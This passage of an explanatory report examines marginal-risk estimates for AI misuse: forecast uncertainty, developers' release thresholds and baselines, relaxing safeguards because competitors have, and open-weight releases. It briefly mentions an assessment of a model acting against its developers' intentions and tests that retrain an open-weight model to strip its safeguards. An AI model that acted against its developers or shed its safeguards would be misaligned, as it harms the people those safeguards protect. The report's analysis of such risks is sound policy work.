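The difference between the columns is a marginal risk measured against a world with slower AI progress. The slow column still includes AI that works as a capable assistant, so the $24 billion gap in 2031 leaves out whatever today's chatbots already add to cybercrime.

The FBI's next annual report will show which forecast for 2026 was closer. It won't show whether AI was the reason.

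### What rare events do to the numbers

The epidemic forecasts will take longer to check. If the chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year, Righetti's baseline, the chance of ten years without one is 98.5%. At 1% a year it is still about 90%, so ten years without an epidemic would do little to show which rate is right. Even fifty years without one would rule out, by the usual statistical standard, only rates above about 6% a year, twenty times the experts' baseline of 0.3%.

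Forecasters have little to correct them, so their estimates can differ widely. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of respondents put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The median of 0.3% does not show this spread. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial had a median of 0.18%, but skill at forecasting a trial may not carry over to forecasting an event that most forecasters will never see. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, used similar models and reached very different conclusions.

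Experts can also underestimate an average when rare disasters account for much of it. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who has seen only ordinary attacks would probably estimate $1 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that its method likely underestimates risks of this kind and recommends modelling the extremes separately.

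*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare or new catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Righetti's 90% ranges are that broad, at 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Different assumptions about how many people want to start an epidemic, or how easily a virus would spread, would raise or lower both estimates together, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't mean that AI might make no difference. The ratio between the estimates, about seven, is probably less uncertain than either one. But a sevenfold increase in a negligible risk is still small, so the ratio alone isn't enough for a decision.

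### Whether a rough number is better than none

The main argument for numerical forecasts is that they can be shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a predicted tenfold rise in damage. If yearly figures hardly change, the model needs a review, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" would fit almost any result. Cybercrime forecasts can already be tested this way. Ransomware complaints to the FBI rose by 14% in 2025, so anyone who had predicted several times as many attacks would have to explain the difference. They might answer that most criminals had not yet adopted the best AI, or that victims report few attacks, and both claims can be investigated.

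Numerical estimates also help locate disagreements. If one expert calls a risk "low" and another calls it "serious", they may argue for years without finding out why. If both estimate the factors that are multiplied to give the risk, they may find that they agree about laboratory skill but differ a hundredfold on how many people would try.

Readers could mistake a 0.3% risk of an epidemic for a measured rate, like the rate of car accidents, when it is the median of a set of guesses. Repeating the calculation with simulated experts makes it look more thorough without adding any observations.

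How precise a risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths a year at about $100 billion. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved the added risk would be worthwhile even if that estimate were twenty times too high. Withholding a useful model might cost society far more. If it cost $50 billion a year and removed all the added risk, it would be worthwhile on Righetti's figure but a large net loss if that figure were twenty times too high.

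## Which baseline developers use when they decide on release

A company has no reliable estimate of a finished model's total risk when deciding whether to release it. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which describe the abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do if a model has one. According to the Frontier Model Forum, these frameworks typically contain two kinds of threshold. A capability threshold describes an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without extra safeguards. A deployment threshold describes what the safeguards must achieve before release. A developer can use a different baseline for each, as Anthropic does.

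### The wording of the thresholds

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, collected the passages in which developers compare their models with a baseline. The first five rows of the table give the wording they found in October 2025. The last row comes from the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July.

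| Developer | Test | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Would the model "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario? | Everything else available, including other companies' models |
| Amazon | Does it give attackers "material" uplift? | Public research and "existing tools, such as internet search" |
| Microsoft | What is its "marginal capability uplift"? | Tools and information now available, including open-weight models |
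| Google DeepMind | Does it need the recommended protection against theft? | Public models of similar ability with weaker security |
| OpenAI | Can the company relax its safeguards? | A competitor's equally dangerous model without "comparable" safeguards |
| Anthropic | Can it "functionally substitute" for the few experts able to develop new weapons? | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

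Meta's test is the hardest to meet, because a model is "critical" only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release equally capable models a week apart, and either model would let a small group make a weapon it could not have made before. The first release could be critical by this test, but the second could not, because the group would already have the first. If both came out on the same day, neither would be essential, even though both would be dangerous compared with the AI of 2023. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

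Amazon's "existing tools" may or may not include other companies' chatbots, so a reader can't tell which baseline it uses. Microsoft's wording is clearer, and it means the baseline rises whenever anyone publishes a better open-weight model.

### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

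The second threshold concerns new weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets this team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do in a world with AI no better than that of 2023, so it can't use a competitor's similar product as a reason to place its own model below the threshold.

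When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it was not fully confident that the model had crossed the first threshold, but treated the model as if it had. It decided that the model had not crossed the second threshold, mainly because Mythos 5 was weak at coming up with new ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. Anthropic called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the second threshold came from the crop-disease exercise, in which most of the generalist teams outscored the specialists.

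A threshold that requires a model to replace an expert is much harder to meet than one that requires it to add to the risk. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. A model could double such a team's chances and still fall below the replacement threshold if the team still needed its world-leading specialist.

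Anthropic added safeguards against both kinds of weapon anyway. The public version of the model, Fable 5, has filters that pass requests about advanced biology to a less capable model, and only vetted users can use the full biological abilities. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies commit in advance to warning levels between the two thresholds. This would make it harder for a company to justify a convenient answer after seeing the results, and outsiders could see how close a model had come to the higher threshold.

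Anthropic's assessment compared Mythos 5 with competitors' models at one point. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-funded state would have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights, but says it has no reason to think this is more likely than for other models on the market. This comparison covers only the chance of theft, but a thief would also gain more from Mythos 5 if it is more capable than the other models.

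In September, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the conclusion about new weapons depends mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its judgement and ideas lacking. The results of such tests can vary widely from panel to panel, as the chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 showed.

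The thresholds can also change between models. Anthropic revised its definition of the second threshold on May 26 to describe the threat more accurately, two weeks before it published the verdict on Mythos 5. Readers comparing models that stayed below "the threshold" need to check that its definition was the same for each.

### A fixed baseline or a moving one

Alaga and Chen's *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two main baselines. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

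The choice of baseline matters most over a series of releases. Suppose ten releases each add 10% to the risk before them. Measured against a post-AI baseline, each release adds only 10%, but together they raise the total risk to about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59).

If a company releases ten models, each 10% riskier than the one before, and its rule is to accept any increase below 20%, all ten pass when it compares each model with the previous one. If it uses a fixed baseline instead, the second model fails, because the risk is then 21% above the starting level. The moving baseline also favors small steps, since a company can raise the risk by 159% over ten releases, but a single release that added as much would break its rule.

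Several developers together can raise the total risk faster than any one of them notices. If ten companies each add 1% a month, the total more than triples in a year, while each company's own releases add only about 13%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep".

Whether a 2.6-fold increase is acceptable depends on the starting level. Going from one chance in a million to 2.6 in a million may not matter, but going from 1% to 2.6% would. A post-AI comparison doesn't show the starting level because it leaves out the total.

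The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company that keeps a fixed baseline could fall behind less careful competitors, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for deciding which models to release. Once several available models are well above the 2023 level, a new model will probably exceed the baseline too, even if it gives attackers nothing they don't already have.

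A developer can report both figures. In the example, the tenth release adds 10% to the existing risk, and total risk is 159% higher than at the start. The first figure helps the developer decide whether holding back that model would achieve much, while the second shows whether the industry as a whole has a problem. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Anthropic now promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

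Developers also compare new models with their own earlier ones. Anthropic rated the risk of Claude Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions as very low, partly because the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which had already received that rating. This is a sensible way to avoid repeating months of work, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

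### Lowering safeguards because a competitor has

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The six belonged to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework had a section on the subject, while Amazon's mentioned only "existing tools", which might include other models. These policies seem to allow such a comparison, but the finding doesn't show that any of the six companies has weakened its safeguards as a result.

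OpenAI's policy allowed the company to relax its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed that a competitor's model was as dangerous and less protected, and had concluded that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The last condition prevented OpenAI from having the weakest safeguards in the industry, but it still let the least careful company determine how far the others could relax theirs.

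Williams and colleagues divide the comparison into three steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. **Is the competitor's model as capable?** Companies struggle to answer this even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. A competitor's published scores may come from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do.
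2. **Are its safeguards weaker?** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't see all of them by using the model. Two companies may also get equal protection from different methods.
3. **Would relaxing one's own safeguards leave the total risk about the same?** This is true only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both.

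If a company had an 80% chance of getting each step right, and the steps were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time.

The third step can fail even when the first two are correct. Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, but only 40 know about the competitor's poorly protected model and can use it. If a famous chatbot drops its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 40 to 100. The comparison would be right only if all 100 were already using the other model.

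Comparing a new chatbot with those already available works even less well for accidents than for deliberate misuse. An attacker needs only one model that will help, but each ordinary user depends on the safeguards of the model they use. If poorly protected chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use them, and a second such chatbot exposes its own users to that advice.

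In early 2025 Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025, but still allowed weaker security when comparable public models had weaker security.

Anthropic has changed its policy more. The first version, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions because of a competitor only in an "extreme emergency". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

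If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must now publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards, how that affected its decision, and what it has done to promote regulation. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve. These rules make the argument easier for outsiders to criticise, but they don't limit how much risk it can justify.

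The comparison can also make Anthropic stricter. Two of its commitments apply to models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own for as long as it needs to make a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but neither commitment requires one when the evidence about competitors is unclear.

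### How open-weight releases change the baseline

Releasing an open-weight model can permanently raise the post-AI baseline because nobody can recall the model, whereas a hosted model no longer counts toward the baseline if its owner withdraws it.

OpenAI delayed the 2025 release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, in which it retrained the model to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might. It then concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and published the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this standard a moving target. They report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since, and that within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

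OpenAI's retraining test was strong because it measured what attackers could get from the model after removing its safeguards. The comparison with closed models is more doubtful, because a closed model that refuses to help, and whose owner bans people who persist, is much less useful to an attacker than an equally capable model that anyone can alter. Once gpt-oss was available, it also became part of the baseline for the next developer, who could release something slightly more dangerous and reach the same conclusion.

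A developer can also try to limit what an open-weight model adds. Suppose a company leaves material on cyberattacks out of the training data, which cuts the model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, and its previous model scored 30%. The new model scores 10 points lower than it would have with that material and 50 points higher than its predecessor. The 50-point increase is closer to the marginal risk, because nobody outside the company had the version that scored 90%. A full answer would also need the scores of other companies' open-weight models. Once the weights are public, a developer can describe a later open-weight model that scores 79% as adding nothing.

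*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls filtering training data one of the most durable defences available, because users can't reactivate an ability the model never learned. Users can still supply the missing information when they use the model.

The same framework recommends treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since more people can misuse it and nobody can monitor how they use it. But it also suggests lighter checks for open-weight models that are well below the best closed ones. These recommendations can conflict, because a model may be far behind the best closed models and still be the most capable one that an attacker can run without supervision.

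Who gains from a release depends on what each group could have got without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses this as a formula:

added capability = usefulness of the model × chance that the group would still have no substitute

Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers would take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, such as a stolen or foreign model, and that defenders would take about 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easily available, may not find one. The table shows how much an immediate release adds for each group, as a share of the model's full usefulness.

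| Group | Added one year later | Added two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunistic attackers with no substitute | 100% | 100% |

On these assumptions, withholding the AI model delays defenders more than the most capable attackers, which is an argument for releasing it. But withholding it also keeps it from opportunists, who gain the most from a release. The waiting times are assumed, not measured, and Commey finds that the best policy can be anything from tightly controlled access to almost unrestricted release, depending on the values chosen. Commey's model is still useful because it shows that one release can have several baselines. For example, a spy agency may already have something as good as the released AI model when a teenager does not.

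### Whether other companies' risks are an excuse

Even an accurate comparison with competitors may not justify a release. If a laboratory's security were so poor that it might cause a pandemic, nobody would accept the excuse that another laboratory was just as careless. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

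They also give the legal example of a worker who has jobs at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that their own failure to provide protection made no difference because the worker would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five owners liable.

A defender of the comparison can reply that when several developers have already made a disaster likely, one more changes little. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making such an AI safe. The first developer to build one decides the outcome, so the chance of disaster is 90% of the chance that at least one developer builds one. The last column shows the same calculation with a 1% chance of building such an AI.

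| Number of developers | Risk if each has an 80% chance | Risk if each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 72.0% | 0.90% |
| Two | 86.4% | 1.79% |
| Three | 89.3% | 2.67% |

In the middle column, the third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points of risk, but any of the three can claim to be the third. The risk would fall by 2.9 points if one of them stopped, and by 89.3 points if all three did. The three companies' marginal figures add up to less than 9 points, so most of the risk doesn't appear in any of them, just as no mine owner in the asbestos case made a difference alone.

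How much risk another developer adds also depends on how high the risk already is. If each developer has a separate 1% chance of causing harm, the third adds nearly as much risk as the first. Misuse can be different, because attackers can switch between models. A third chatbot may add almost nothing for someone who already has two that will help, even if the overall risk is small.

Anthropic's argument about the least careful developers setting the pace goes further than this reply. If a careful company makes the others safer, its presence reduces the total risk, so its marginal contribution to risk is negative. That could be true, but it is hard to check, and Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the claim.

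### The burden of proof

The wording of a threshold affects who has to prove what. Under Meta's test, a model isn't critical until someone shows that the catastrophe would not happen without it, so unclear evidence favours release. Anthropic recommends that developers with models above its thresholds make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which favours stronger safeguards when there is doubt. Anthropic was unsure about both thresholds for Mythos 5, and treated the model as having crossed the first but not the second.

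Governments face the same question about regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants to keep to existing regulation until "we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Seventeen researchers, including Bommasani, who co-wrote the six-step framework, took a milder position, asking for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily, and for research on the marginal risk of each kind of harm.

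Asking for this evidence is reasonable. Restrictions on useful models deprive people of some of the models' benefits, and a rule against chatbots that repeat information found in any library would do so without making anyone safer.

Casper and colleagues answer that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies hold much of the information and have little reason to publish what makes them look bad. A record without accidents may also be weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine flights without a disaster rule out only failure rates above about 28% per flight.

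Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with their models from rules about the procedures developers must follow, such as registering models with the government, paying for independent risk assessments and reporting incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits, but they think it is a reason to adopt procedural rules, because these produce evidence and cost much less.

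This is a convincing answer to people who would postpone all regulation, but the rules would need to require the right information. An incident report shows that someone misused a model but has no comparison group. To learn about marginal risk, a government would have to make developers state their baselines and publish results for people with and without the model.

The burden of proof matters most for open-weight models. Their developers can't act on evidence that arrives after release, so the case for requiring evidence before release is stronger.
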